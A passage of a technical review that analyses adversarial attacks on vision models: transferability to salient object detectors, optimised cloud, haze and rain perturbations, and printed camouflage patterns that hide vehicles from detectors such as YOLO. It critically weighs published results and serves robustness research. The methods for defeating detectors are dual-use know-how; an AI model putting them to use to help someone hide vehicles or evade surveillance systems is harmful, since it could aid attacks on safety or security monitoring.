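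Similarity between two models also can't by itself explain why an attack transfers better in one direction than the other. In the survey, PiCANet's score drops by 0.006 under the attack computed on SRM, while SRM's drops by 0.045 under the attack computed on PiCANet. Blur and random noise also affect PiCANet less than the other two models, so some networks may be harder to disturb whatever the surrogate.

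U²-Net provides the best evidence that an attack can transfer between models without a shared pretrained backbone. It was trained from scratch, while BASNet uses a pretrained ResNet-34. The two networks fail about equally often under MI-FGSM (33.4% and 31.7%) and under Jadena (51.2% and 49.8%). They may still have learned similar features from similar training images.

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), which introduced Dense Adversary Generation, comes closer to isolating the effect of training data. It tested transfer between two box detectors of the same design trained on different data. An attack computed on the first lowered the second's mean average precision from 56.03% to 25.40%, and the reverse attack lowered the first's from 58.70% to 30.41%. Attacks can therefore transfer well between networks with different training data, though these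 two shared an architecture and probably a pretrained backbone.

To separate the causes, researchers would need to train pairs of SOD networks that differ in only one respect:

- one network starts from ImageNet weights and the other from random weights, with the same design and training images;
- both have the same pretrained backbone and training images, but the layers after the backbone differ;
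- both have the same design and starting weights, but they train on different images.

The attack and its noise bound should be the same throughout, and each pair needs several training runs because two runs of the same design can also differ. To test the third explanation, researchers could compute two attacks on the same network with the same noise bound, one that flattens the network's features and one that targets its saliency map. Comparing Jadena with MI-FGSM does not isolate the effect of the loss, because they also differ in surrogate and exposure.

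### Recent attacks on classifiers

Transfer can be much stronger in image classification. In *CAA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on one classifier at a time and tested them on 22 classifiers, with a perturbation bound of 16. The average success rate was as high as 96.3% against the robust classifiers, some of which had been trained on adversarial images to resist attacks. They report this as 13.5% better than the best earlier attack.

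Zou and colleagues use "camouflage" in another sense, to mean that an altered image gets past automatic checks before it reaches the target. Their method combines a coarse pattern that misleads the classifier with a fine one that keeps the image's features close to those of the original. When the target system resizes or compresses the image, it removes much of the fine pattern, and the coarse one takes effect.

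Attacks may also transfer better between SOD networks when they change an image coarsely. Zou and colleagues found that MI-FGSM succeeded more often when they restricted its noise to coarse patterns. TI-MI-FGSM and Jadena's exposure also change an image coarsely, and both do well on networks other than the surrogate. Fine noise may depend more on the details of one network, and it may be lost if another network resizes the image differently.

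The 96.3% was measured on classifiers and is not an estimate for saliency detection. An attack on a classifier only has to change one label, while an attack on a SOD network has to change the predicted values of many pixels. The classifiers also all perform the same task on ImageNet, so the surrogate and target have more in common than, say, ResNet50 and U²-Net do.

None of the transfer experiments described here included an SOD network built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose network such as SAM. If shared backbones cause transfer, such networks should be easy targets, because an attacker could download the same foundation model and use it as the surrogate. Zou and colleagues cite a related attack on segmentation models, UMI-GRAT, in which the attacker knows neither the target's task nor its training data.

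Older SOD networks might be much poorer surrogates than SAM for attacking networks adapted from SAM. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* studies box detectors. It computes attacks on the transformer DETR and tests them separately on DETR variants and on a convolutional detector. A similar study of saliency could compute attacks on SAM and on GateNet, an older SOD network, and compare how well each transfers to networks adapted from SAM.

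### What a fixed set of images can test

The ready-made collection of 56,387 images from Olague et al. makes it simpler to compare networks, since anyone can run a new network on it without computing an attack. The images come from four standard datasets and a set of photographs of the snowy plover, a shorebird.

As noted earlier, such a test measures only transfer on a new network. The worst case for a network f is the largest loss that any permitted change δ can cause:

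max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with no entry larger than ε

To find the worst-case loss of a network f, an attacker has to search for a perturbation δ that suits f. A fixed collection of attacked images contains only a few choices of δ for each image, all made before the new network existed. The loss on these images gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but no upper bound.

The survey's results show that comparing models on a fixed set of attacked images can be misleading. On images computed to attack SRM, PiCANet scores 0.842, almost the same as without an attack, and looks safer than DGRL, which scores 0.780. But attacks computed on each network itself reduce PiCANet to 0.253 and DGRL to 0.248, so the two are about equally vulnerable to such attacks.

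Scores on a fixed set also depend on the surrogate, and the published description of the collection by Olague et al. does not name the models behind its attacks. A developer could train a network on the files, which would improve its score without necessarily protecting it against new attacks. The collection is more informative when a network fails, because failing on an image that people can still read easily is a weakness whichever model produced the image. Images with random noise also allow a fairer comparison between networks, since nobody fitted the noise to a particular one.

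## Perturbations that look like weather, lighting or background

If a computed cloud can make a network miss a ship, a real cloud might too, so attacks that imitate natural conditions such as cloud, haze or uneven light raise a safety concern even when there is no attacker. Studies of ordinary bad weather help show how serious that concern is.

### Adversarial cloud in satellite images

Salient object detection can help find buildings, airports, oil tanks and ships in satellite and drone images. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023) add a simulated cloud to a satellite image and adjust the cloud until the network fails. They presented this attack, AdvCloud, and a defence against it in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* at the computer vision conference WACV in 2024.

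The simulated cloud is a map M with one value per pixel, from 0 for clear air to 1 for opaque white:

M = Σₛ R(f(2ˢ)) / 2ˢ

Here f(2ˢ) is a grid of size 2ˢ filled with random numbers, and R enlarges it to the size of the image. The coarsest grid has a weight of 1/2 and sets the broad shape of the cloud. Each finer grid has half the weight of the one before and adds smaller detail.

The cloudy image Î combines the clean image I with the cloud and an exposure map E:

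Î = I · E · (1 − M) + M

The cloud blocks part of the light from the ground and adds its own white. An ordinary cloudy image has E = 1 everywhere.

AdvCloud starts from an ordinary cloudy image and optimises both maps, M and E, in ten steps. It works like I-FGSM, but each step changes every value of M by 0.003 and every value of E by 0.015 instead of changing the pixels directly. It also subtracts from the loss a penalty that grows as the image looks less like an ordinary cloudy one. The penalty comes from a second network, the discriminator, trained to tell AdvCloud's images from ordinary cloudy ones.

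Each value of M may change by at most 0.03 from its starting value (about 8 levels out of 255), and each value of E by at most 0.06.

Sun and colleagues attacked DAFNet, an SOD network designed for satellite images. They used the EORSSD dataset, which has 1,400 training and 600 test images of aircraft, ships, roads, islands and similar objects. They also tested the altered images on three other networks trained on EORSSD. The table gives the F-measures, including those for two noise attacks that they computed on DAFNet and added to the ordinary cloudy images with a bound of 8.

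| | DAFNet (white-box) | BASNet | U²-Net | RRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.905 | 0.807 | 0.789 | 0.909 |
| Ordinary simulated cloud | 0.825 | 0.727 | 0.617 | 0.835 |
| AdvCloud | 0.257 | 0.640 | 0.550 | 0.748 |
| FGSM on cloudy image | 0.288 | 0.597 | 0.503 | 0.682 |
| PGD on cloudy image | 0.138 | 0.586 | 0.514 | 0.703 |

Ordinary cloud lowers DAFNet's score by 0.08, and optimising the cloud lowers it by another 0.57. On the other three networks, optimisation lowers the score by only a further 0.07 to 0.09. Ordinary cloud alone lowers U²-Net's score by 0.17, which is more than optimisation adds. An attacker who doesn't know the network therefore gains little from AdvCloud beyond the effect of ordinary cloud.

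In Sun and colleagues' four printed examples, DAFNet misses objects in three and marks the wrong thing in the other. The F-measure cannot show how often each outcome occurs across the test set.

### How cloudy the adversarial cloud is

The shape of the cloud seems to have little to do with the attack. For a pixel with brightness 0.4 under a cloud of 0.5, the ordinary cloud raises the brightness to 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.70. If the attack moves both maps to their upper limits, the brightness becomes 0.4 · 1.06 · 0.47 + 0.53 = 0.73. The cloud changes the pixel by 76 levels out of 255, and the attack adds about 7.

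Image-quality figures in the paper's preprint support this. They are given as peak signal-to-noise ratios, which can be converted to a typical (root-mean-square) difference between two images. Ordinary cloudy images differ from the clean ones by about 80 levels, while AdvCloud images differ from the ordinary cloudy ones by only about 4. Most of what a viewer sees is therefore ordinary simulated cloud, and a faint extra layer causes most of the damage to DAFNet.

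That layer doesn't have to look like cloud, because AdvCloud can change M and E separately at every pixel and its formula has no smoothness penalty like the one Jadena puts on its exposure. AdvCloud is therefore close to an ordinary noise attack on a cloudy picture. Only the small bounds and the discriminator keep the result looking natural.

Both maps contribute. Optimising only the exposure lowers DAFNet's F-measure to 0.658, optimising only the cloud lowers it to 0.427, and optimising both lowers it to 0.257. Sun and colleagues did not test random changes to M and E within the same bounds, so these results do not separate the effect of the optimisation from that of slight graininess.

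AdvCloud is weaker than PGD on all four networks and beats FGSM only on DAFNet. According to the preprint, AdvCloud is not the strongest attack but is harder to notice. When attacked images are compared with the ordinary cloudy ones on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity with a maximum of 1, AdvCloud scores 0.88, PGD 0.79 and FGSM 0.63. Part of AdvCloud's advantage may come from changing the image less, since the typical change is about 5 levels for PGD and about 8 for FGSM. A fairer test would weaken PGD until its SSIM score matched AdvCloud's, then compare how much each attack harms detection.

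### Haze, rain and vignetting

Related attacks apply the same idea to other recognition tasks, mostly image classification:

- **Haze.** Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *AdvHaze*, blend the image with whitish light, more strongly for distant parts of the scene, and optimise the brightness of the light and the density of the haze.
- **Rain.** Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, stretch random dots into streaks and optimise their intensity, direction and brightness. They also attacked the box detector Faster R-CNN on road scenes, where its mean average precision fell from 74.6% to 5.6%.
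- **Vignetting.** Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AVA*, darken the image towards its corners, as many lenses do, and optimise the settings of a lens model.

Qing Guo is a co-author of all three papers, the cloud paper and the Jadena paper, so this evidence comes largely from overlapping teams.

### Borrowing texture from the background

Camouflaged object detectors rely on the small differences that remain between an object and its surroundings. For example, a moth may nearly match the bark's colour but have a slightly different texture. An attack can try to remove these differences to hide the object from the network too.

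In *Context-aware target texture perturbation attack for concealed object detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a method called CAT2P. They worry that powerful detectors could expose private parts of the body or military camouflage. CAT2P uses the background's texture to compute a perturbation that disrupts the features distinguishing the object from its surroundings. They say this is difficult because these features vary from scene to scene.

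The method has three modules, called perturbation generation, target localization and perturbation bootstrap. Judging by their names, the first probably produces the perturbation and the second finds the object it should affect. The third module's role is less clear, but it may guide or refine the perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues report that CAT2P preserves the visual quality of the image. The 40% fall in performance mentioned earlier is the largest in their experiments, so the average must be smaller. The figure could also be relative or absolute. For a detector with a score of 0.80, a relative fall would leave 0.48 and an absolute fall would leave 0.40. Either would be milder than the effect of the white-box PGD attack in *ATTACK-COSM*, which cut SINet's weighted F-measure by about three quarters, but CAT2P does not need the detector's weights.

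The approach probably works better on camouflaged objects than on salient ones. A moth on bark needs only a slight change to match the bark, but a red boat on blue water would need a change so large that people, as well as the detector, might stop seeing the boat.

### Weather that nobody optimised

*WXSOD* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for salient object detection in bad weather and poor light, with 12,891 training images and two test sets.

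The synthetic test set has 1,500 images. Chen and colleagues took outdoor scenes from existing datasets, including DUTS, ECSSD and HKU-IS, and used an image-editing library to add fog, rain, snow, darkness, overexposure or a mixture of two kinds of weather. They left 167 images clean. The correct masks come from the original datasets, so a detector is still expected to find the object even if the added weather nearly hides it.

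The real test set has 554 photographs showing fog, rain, snow, darkness or overexposure. Chen and colleagues found more than 1,500 candidates through search engines and filtered them by content, quality and type of weather. Seven people then marked the salient object independently, and an object counted as salient if at least half of them chose it.

They compared 17 existing SOD methods with their own network, WFANet, which has an extra branch that learns to recognise the type of weather. They mention using the same loss function for all the methods, so they presumably trained every network on the WXSOD images. The scores below are F-measures averaged over all thresholds.

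| | Synthetic test set | Real test set |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 17 methods (MINet) | 0.622 | 0.643 |
| Median of the 17 methods | 0.821 | 0.839 |
| Highest of the 17 methods | 0.868 (GeleNet) | 0.874 (TCGNet) |
| WFANet | 0.871 | 0.883 |

Most of the 17 methods perform fairly well, and 15 do better on real weather than on synthetic weather. MINet and ADMNet, the two smallest networks, are among the three weakest on both test sets. In the printed examples, the networks often miss part of an object's outline or mark some of the background as part of the object. In an image with snow and fog, one network treats the area inside a dog's outline as background.

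These scores don't show how much the weather reduces accuracy, because Chen and colleagues do not report how the 17 methods perform on clean versions of the same images. Their experiment with WFANet, in which they trained it on different sets of images and tested each version on both test sets, gives a better idea.

| WFANet's training images | Synthetic test set | Real test set |
|---|---|---|
| DUTS, no added weather | 0.773 | 0.869 |
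| WXSOD scenes, no added weather | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| WXSOD scenes with added weather | 0.871 | 0.883 |

Training with weather adds about 0.10 on the synthetic test set but only 0.01 on the real one, so a network trained on clean pictures seems to handle photographs of real weather almost as well as one trained for it. The synthetic weather is either harsher than real weather or unlike it in ways the network can learn.

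But the real photographs are probably easier than those a camera on a car or drone would take. People tend to take and share pictures in which the subject is visible, Chen and colleagues removed poor-quality candidates, and the annotators had to agree on the salient object. A photograph in which fog hid the object would probably be filtered out at one of these stages, so the test set may leave out much of the worst weather.

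### A bad case and an average

A benchmark estimates the average loss over a sample of conditions, while an attack searches for the largest loss among the conditions it allows.

AdvCloud finds one bad case for each image but doesn't estimate how often such a case would occur. The harm it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, since ten gradient steps may miss something more harmful. WXSOD gives an average over its photographs but can easily miss rare failures. If one photograph in 1,000 had weather that made a network lose the object completely, a random sample of 554 would have only a 43% chance of including one.

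An average can also hide failures within the sample. A network could score 0.87 by marking every object slightly inaccurately, or by marking 482 of the 554 objects perfectly and missing the other 72. The first kind of error might be acceptable for cropping pictures, but the second would be dangerous in a system that has to detect every object. The success rate used for Jadena would help distinguish these cases, but Chen and colleagues do not report it.

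A third kind of test would fall between the two. Researchers could place 100 ordinary clouds over each satellite image, one at a time, and report the average and worst results. The worst result would show how much unlucky weather can harm detection without an optimiser designing the clouds. None of the studies discussed here did this.

### Whether the optimised conditions could occur in nature

The AdvCloud pattern is very unlikely to occur by chance. DAFNet receives images of 256 by 256 pixels, so the cloud map has 65,536 values, and the attack chooses whether to raise or lower each one. If all the values mattered equally to the loss and the directions were random, small changes would typically have 1/√65,536, or 1/256, of the optimised effect. Thick real clouds can also do harm, but the tests with ordinary simulated clouds already measure that kind of damage.

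Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who alters the image between the satellite and the program that processes it, for example during transmission. They do not claim that the weather could produce their pattern, and they did not compare their clouds with real ones. The discriminator's examples of ordinary cloud came from the same formula, so it can only make the attack resemble simulated cloud.

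The haze and vignetting studies come closer to testing natural conditions, because each includes a simple version with only a few physical settings. The simple haze has the same density and light throughout the scene, so the attack adjusts only two numbers. The simple vignetting attack adjusts four numbers, which set the focal length, the strength of the darkening and the tilt of the camera. The freer versions let these effects vary across the picture. The table gives the range of white-box success rates across four classifiers, where success means a wrong label.

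| | Few physical settings | Varied across the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Haze (ImageNet) | 3–9% | 96–100% |
| Vignetting (DEV, 1,000 ImageNet-style images) | 9–21% | 97–99% |

These attacks get almost all their power from varying the effect across the image. Gao and colleagues justify this for haze on the grounds that real air is uneven and sunlight may fall on only part of a scene. They smooth the haze with a filter to keep it plausible, but they do not compare its patterns with measurements of real haze. Tian and colleagues describe their four-setting version as a way to study realistic vignetting and their less constrained version as the better attack.

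The low figures for simple haze cover only a narrow range of densities. Gao and colleagues started at a density of 0.10 and used ten steps of 0.01, so the density could only end up between 0 and 0.20. Thicker fog might cause far more errors.

Ordinary rain did much more damage in the study by Zhai and colleagues. The classifier Inception v3 mislabelled 4.1% of their clean images, 45.5% of the images with heavier ordinary rain and 98.6% of those with optimised rain. As with AdvCloud, much of the advantage over ordinary weather disappears on classifiers that the attack did not use. Three such classifiers mislabelled 42–44% of the images with ordinary rain and 50–63% of those with optimised rain. Zhai and colleagues matched the two kinds of rain by the area that the streaks cover, so differences in brightness may account for part of the remaining gap.

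They were also the only ones to test realism with human participants and outdoors. Thirty participants rated 60 rainy images on a five-point scale, and the optimised rain scored about as well as rain from a physical simulation. This shows that the images look believable, though the rain patterns in them may never occur in real weather.

In the outdoor trial, the researchers poured water from a watering can and used an electric fan to match the intensity and direction of the computed rain. They could not reproduce its brightness and texture, and the resulting photograph did not look very similar to the computed image, but Faster R-CNN failed on both. The researchers did not report a success rate over repeated attempts or a comparison with water poured without the computed settings. Given how much ordinary rain harmed the classifiers, any shower of the same strength might have fooled the detector.

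## Camouflage patterns on physical objects

An attacker who can't edit a camera's images has to change the object itself. The five studies discussed here design patterns for vehicles, mainly to deceive bounding-box detectors. None of them tests a pattern on an SOD or CoSOD network, so their results apply to saliency only by analogy.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because a box detector has to name the vehicle as well as find it, and a wrong name counts as a miss. *TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2025) describes patterns that made YOLOv8, a widely used detector, miss a truck by labelling parts of it as apples or suitcases. SOD has no class labels, so the camouflage would fail if a network mistook the truck for a suitcase but still marked it.

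The studies score detectors by average precision (AP). The calculation is like the one for saliency maps, except that it ranks boxes instead of pixels. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. A perfect detector has an AP of 1.

### Why an object is harder to camouflage than a file

An attack on a file adjusts the pixels of a single image. A painted pattern stays the same while almost everything else in the image changes:

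- **Viewpoint.** A camera in front of a car sees the bonnet, and a camera beside it sees the doors. Each view shows only part of the pattern, and curved panels distort it.
- **Distance.** A distant car covers few pixels, so fine details of the pattern blur together.
- **Light and weather.** Shade darkens the colours and fog washes them out. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, note that fog of a certain density can hide parts of a pattern completely.
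- **Printing.** A printer cannot reproduce every colour exactly, and stickers reflect light and may sit slightly out of place.

A car can be any colour, so physical camouflage attacks don't need a small perturbation bound like the 16 levels common in attacks on image files.

### Averaging over many views

The usual answer to changing conditions is to choose the pattern that works best on average. Researchers call this expectation over transformation:

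maximise the average of L(f(I(T, c)), y) over c

T is the pattern, and c is one combination of camera angle, distance and light. I(T, c) is the resulting image, f is the detector, y is the correct answer, and L is the detector's loss. When the attack is on an image file, this average includes only one image.

Zhou and colleagues computed a camouflage pattern, RAUCA, from 32,768 images of a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The images covered 16 combinations of sun height and fog density. RAUCA lowered the average precision (AP) of six detectors to a mean of 0.082, while a pattern computed in one kind of weather lowered it only to 0.233. Weather may not explain the entire difference, because RAUCA's larger image set also had more varied camera positions and a more realistic surface material. RAUCA worked almost as well in conditions not included in those images, such as rain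 and a dust storm, where the mean AP was 0.084.

A camouflage pattern can have a good average score and still fail from one view. Suppose a detector reports a car when its confidence score is above 0.5. Pattern A gives scores of 0.1 from the front, rear and left but 0.9 from the right, for an average of 0.30. Pattern B gives 0.35 from every side. Pattern A has the better average, even though the detector still finds the car from the right and pattern B hides it from every side.

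In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) identify this as a weakness of earlier attacks. Their method searches for the conditions in which the pattern works worst and gives them more weight. In simulation, this lowered the mean AP of six detectors from 0.097 to 0.068.

### Differentiable rendering

To improve a pattern using gradients, the attacker needs to know how the loss depends on each pixel and how each pixel depends on the pattern. An ordinary simulator draws the picture without showing how its pixels depend on the pattern. Some early studies trained a neural network to imitate the simulator, and others searched for patterns by trial and selection.

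A differentiable renderer is a program that draws a 3D object and can also pass gradients back from the picture to the object's surface. It uses the chain rule:

∂L/∂T = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂T

For example, suppose a pixel takes 70% of its colour from one point on the pattern and 30% from the next. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in the pixel's value, it rises by 1.4 for each unit increase in the first point's value and by 0.6 for the second. For each point, the attack adds up these contributions over all the pixels and views in which the point appears.

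Basic renderers place the pattern correctly but draw light poorly. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a network that takes the light and weather from a simulator picture of the car and applies them to the rendered one. In simulation, this strengthened the attack, lowering mean AP from 0.201 with the basic renderer to 0.091, and placing the pattern's points better lowered it to 0.082. Dimitriu and colleagues similarly use a picture of the truck in plain grey to capture the shadows on it.

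Lou and colleagues replace the renderer with 3D Gaussian splatting, which uses photographs to build a scene from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. In the standard version, a blob's colour can depend on the viewing angle, so an attack could give the car a pattern that changes with the angle, which paint could not reproduce. Lou and colleagues prevent this by modelling the surface colour separately from the light.

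### Dual Attention Suppression

Most of these attacks directly lower the detector's confidence that a vehicle is present. Dual Attention Suppression (DAS), which Jiakai Wang and colleagues published in 2021, aims to reduce both model attention and human attention to the vehicle. Model attention is a heat map of the image regions that most influence the detector's output. DAS tries to escape human attention by making the pattern look natural.

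DAS is the physical attack most closely related to saliency. SOD networks learn from people's judgements of what stands out, so a pattern that escapes human attention might also lower the values in a saliency map. Model attention is a less useful guide because it helps explain one detector's decision, such as whether a box contains a car, and doesn't predict where people look.

A shift in model attention may result from a missed detection rather than cause it. Dimitriu and colleagues computed YOLOv8 heat maps for a truck with and without their pattern. The heat map covered the plain truck but moved to the surroundings when the pattern was added, although their attack has no term for attention.

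DAS did poorly in later tests. When Zhou and colleagues printed the pattern and stuck it on a 1:12 model car, six detectors had an average AP of 0.905, against 0.924 for a plain car. Two of the six, YOLOv3 and YOLOX, had slightly higher AP with DAS than without it. In simulated weather that was new to RAUCA, random colours did better than DAS, with a mean AP of 0.591 against 0.671.

These figures come from the developers of a rival method. In *CNCA*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also found DAS weaker than random colours, but the same four researchers wrote both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first. They say DAS did poorly mainly because it covers only part of the car. This is plausible, since FCA, a pattern from the same period that covers the whole car, lowered the average AP on printed models to 0.744.

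DAS doesn't seem to look especially natural either. Lyu and colleagues asked 45 people to rate pictures of cars from 1 (not natural at all) to 5 (very natural). DAS scored 2.05, FCA 2.11 and a plain car 4.68. Unnatural patterns can still go unnoticed, so a better test of DAS would record where people look.

Zhou and colleagues took 4,032 photographs of seven model cars. Running SOD networks on such photographs would also show whether any of the patterns lower saliency. Some patterns may raise it, because a vivid pattern that disrupts a box detector could make the car stand out more from its surroundings.

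### Results in simulation

Patterns optimised in a simulator can hide objects almost completely from the detector they were optimised against. TACO lowered the average precision (AP) of YOLOv8 from 0.7295 to 0.0099. The table compares TACO with three patterns optimised against YOLOv3, an older detector.

| Pattern | Simulated test | Detectors | AP, plain | AP, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Truck, 7,000 images | YOLOv8 | 0.730 | 0.010 |
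| TACO | Truck, 7,000 images | Five others | 0.613–0.838 | 0.049–0.316 |
| RAUCA | Car, 7,687 images | Mean of six | 0.751 | 0.082 |
| CNCA | Car, 8,192 images | Mean of six | 0.779 | 0.495 |
| R-PGA | Car | YOLOv3 | 0.525 | 0.023 |

Dimitriu and colleagues computed the TACO camouflage pattern for a truck using 18 places in a scene built with the graphics software Unreal Engine 5, then tested it at other places in the same scene. The pattern covers the truck's painted body, which makes up about 80% of its visible surface. They used one truck model, included no bad weather or night scenes, and did not test the pattern on a physical object.

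A low AP can also make an object seem better hidden than it is, because AP falls when false boxes outrank the correct ones, even if the detector still finds the object. With TACO, the detector FCOS had an AP of 0.241 but still detected the truck in 55% of the images, compared with 75% with plain paint.

An ordinary military camouflage pattern did little to hide the truck from detectors. It raised YOLOv8's average precision (AP) from 0.730 to 0.806. Among the other five detectors, AP rose for three and fell for two. Designing camouflage to deceive people is therefore a different problem from computing patterns to deceive detectors, at least for this truck.

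Newer detectors may also resist patterns computed on older ones. Lou and colleagues tested R-PGA on DINO and GLIP, which they describe as vision foundation models. AP fell from 0.899 to 0.742 on DINO and from 0.939 to 0.675 on GLIP, far less than on YOLOv3. Both detectors kept most of their AP, although Lou and colleagues conclude that the pattern compromises even advanced systems. A pattern computed on DINO or GLIP might lower their AP further.

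### Repainting vehicles in photographs

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) repaint vehicles in real photographs rather than in a simulator. They use a generative image model that changes a vehicle's appearance but preserves its shape. One version of the attack matches the vehicle to its immediate surroundings, and another matches it to something typical of the scene, such as sky for an aeroplane or water for a boat.

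The test on everyday photographs used 400 images from COCO, a standard dataset. The average precision (AP) of the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 85.6% to 15.0% when vehicles matched their surroundings and to 16.6% when they matched the scene. The AP of ViTDet, a transformer-based detector, fell from 91.4% to 19.2% and 12.5%, respectively. In 728 aerial images of New Zealand, Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 98.3% to 18.3% and 27.5%, respectively.

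These are white-box results. On COCO, when Fang and colleagues computed the changes on one detector and tested them on others, AP was between 30% and 40%. Part of the effect comes from the unusual colours alone. Repainting vehicles to match their surroundings, without optimising against a detector, lowered Faster R-CNN's AP on COCO from 85.6% to 67.2%.

The large drops on COCO were measured on edited photographs, so they do not show that paint on a real vehicle would have the same effect. The model can give each vehicle a new appearance for each photograph, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for 3D shape, surface material or changes of viewpoint. When they moved vehicles painted to match the scene into new backgrounds, AP was 38.2%, compared with 99.5% for unaltered vehicles.

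In a small physical experiment, Fang and colleagues also projected the edited images onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room. The phone that took the pictures stood close to the projector, so it photographed the pattern from almost the same angle as the projection. All 15 images counted as successes, but the criterion was generous because a vehicle counted as detected only if the detector was at least 80.6% confident on the COCO images or 94.8% confident on the aerial ones. For one group of COCO images, they report only that confidence was below 71%, so some of those vehicles might still have counted as detected at a threshold of 50%.

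### Printed patterns on model cars

Three of the studies tested printed patterns on scale models. The patterns lowered AP substantially, but the detectors still found many of the cars.

| Pattern | Model | Photographs per pattern | Detectors | AP, plain | AP, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUCA | 1:12 | 576 | Mean of six | 0.924 | 0.448 |
| CNCA | 1:12 | 96 | Mean of five | 0.758 | 0.433 |
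| R-PGA | 1:24 | About 1,200 | YOLOv3 | 0.913 | 0.284 |

Zhou and colleagues photographed their model cars in sunlight, shadow and darkness at three places. They report camera distances of 5 and 10 cm, which would correspond to 0.6 and 1.2 metres from a full-sized car. A phone that close could hardly fit the car into the picture, so the figures may be misprints. In the simulation, the camera was between 2.5 and 22.5 metres away.

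Lou and colleagues photographed a smaller model car from all sides at 20 to 50 cm, equivalent to 4.8 to 12 metres for a full-size car. Both patterns they tested hid the car less well in low light. AP rose from 0.185 in normal light to 0.364 in low light with R-PGA, and from 0.235 to 0.815 with GCAC, an attack from 2025. The GCAC pattern therefore hid the car well in normal light but did little to hide it in low light.

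Zhou and colleagues, who developed RAUCA, and Lou and colleagues both tested it and an earlier pattern called ACTIVE on YOLOv3. Both teams found that each pattern cuts AP by at least half, but they disagree about which lowers it more. Zhou and colleagues report an AP of 0.298 for RAUCA and 0.427 for ACTIVE, while Lou and colleagues report 0.345 for RAUCA and 0.328 for ACTIVE.

Lou and colleagues call RAUCA the best competing method and report that R-PGA beat it by 0.061. But ACTIVE did better than RAUCA in their test, and R-PGA's lead over ACTIVE was 0.044. Each team's method came first in its own comparison, so small differences between patterns are weak evidence that one is better than another.

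### Why results shrink outside the simulator

Printed patterns usually reduce a detector's AP by a smaller share than the same patterns do in simulation. For instance, RAUCA removes 89% of the plain car's average AP in CARLA and 52% on the model car. The table gives these shares for the patterns that Zhou and colleagues tested in both settings. DTA, a pattern from 2022, repeats a small design over the whole car, as ACTIVE does.

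| Pattern | Share of AP lost in simulation | Share of AP lost on model car |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9% | 2% |
| FCA | 40% | 19% |
| DTA | 59% | 28% |
| ACTIVE | 71% | 46% |
| RAUCA | 89% | 52% |

The patterns rank in the same order in both columns, which suggests that a simulator can at least show which pattern is better, but results from Lou and colleagues contradict this. Their YOLOv3 results include AP values for GRAC, another attack from 2025.

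| Pattern | AP in simulation | AP on model car |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.525 | 0.913 |
| ACTIVE | 0.346 | 0.328 |
| DTA | 0.193 | 0.833 |
| GCAC | 0.152 | 0.562 |
| RAUCA | 0.121 | 0.345 |
| GRAC | 0.112 | 0.627 |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.284 |

ACTIVE is the weakest of the six patterns in simulation but the second best on the model car. DTA gives a low AP in simulation but barely hides the printed car. Simulated results therefore don't reliably predict how well a printed pattern works or how it compares with others.

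Lou and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. Simulated scenes look different from real ones, attacks tend to omit or oversimplify lighting, and averaging leaves some conditions in which the pattern fails. The low-light results for GCAC fit the second and third reasons.

The photographs may also be easier for the detector. In both studies, plain cars had a higher AP in photographs than in simulation, perhaps because CARLA's scenes included thick fog, night and distant cars. A car is harder to camouflage when the detector recognises the plain version easily.

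Another reason, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that repeated designs such as ACTIVE don't line up on the real car exactly as they did in the computation. Yet ACTIVE remained effective in the other team's test, so precise placement cannot be essential for every pattern. A repeated design may even tolerate small placement errors better, because similar shapes appear all over the car.

CNCA worked better on the model car than in simulation. It lowered YOLOv3's AP by 49% on the car, from 0.705 to 0.363, and by 32% in simulation, from 0.712 to 0.485. With only 96 photographs, the choice of views could account for some of that difference.

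Simulated results also vary between tests. The same four researchers reported a mean AP of 0.220 for ACTIVE in the RAUCA paper and 0.504 in the CNCA paper, though both tests used the same simulator and type of car, and mostly the same detectors. Neither paper explains the difference.

None of these studies put a pattern on a full-sized vehicle and tested it on a street. The photographs of model cars in sunlight come closest, but they leave out dirt, motion blur and the haze between a camera and a distant car, so results on real roads could be even weaker.

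### Effect and natural appearance

Patterns optimised point by point tend to look like vivid, irregular graffiti, which may deceive a detector but attract people's attention. Lyu and colleagues designed CNCA to reduce this problem. A text-to-image model generates the pattern from a description such as "yellow black graffiti", and the attack adjusts the model's input to lower the detector's confidence. The attack limits this adjustment to keep the pattern close to the description.

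In the survey of 45 people, CNCA scored 2.84 for naturalness, above ACTIVE's 1.84 but far below the plain car's 4.68. Its more natural appearance did not make it less effective than ACTIVE in simulation, where the two had almost the same mean AP (0.495 for CNCA and 0.504 for ACTIVE).

Lyu and colleagues argue that loosening the limit makes the pattern more effective but less natural. Their test with YOLOv3 only partly supports this.

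| Limit on the adjustment | AP of YOLOv3 | Naturalness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.481 | 1.46 |
| None | 0.520 | 1.71 |

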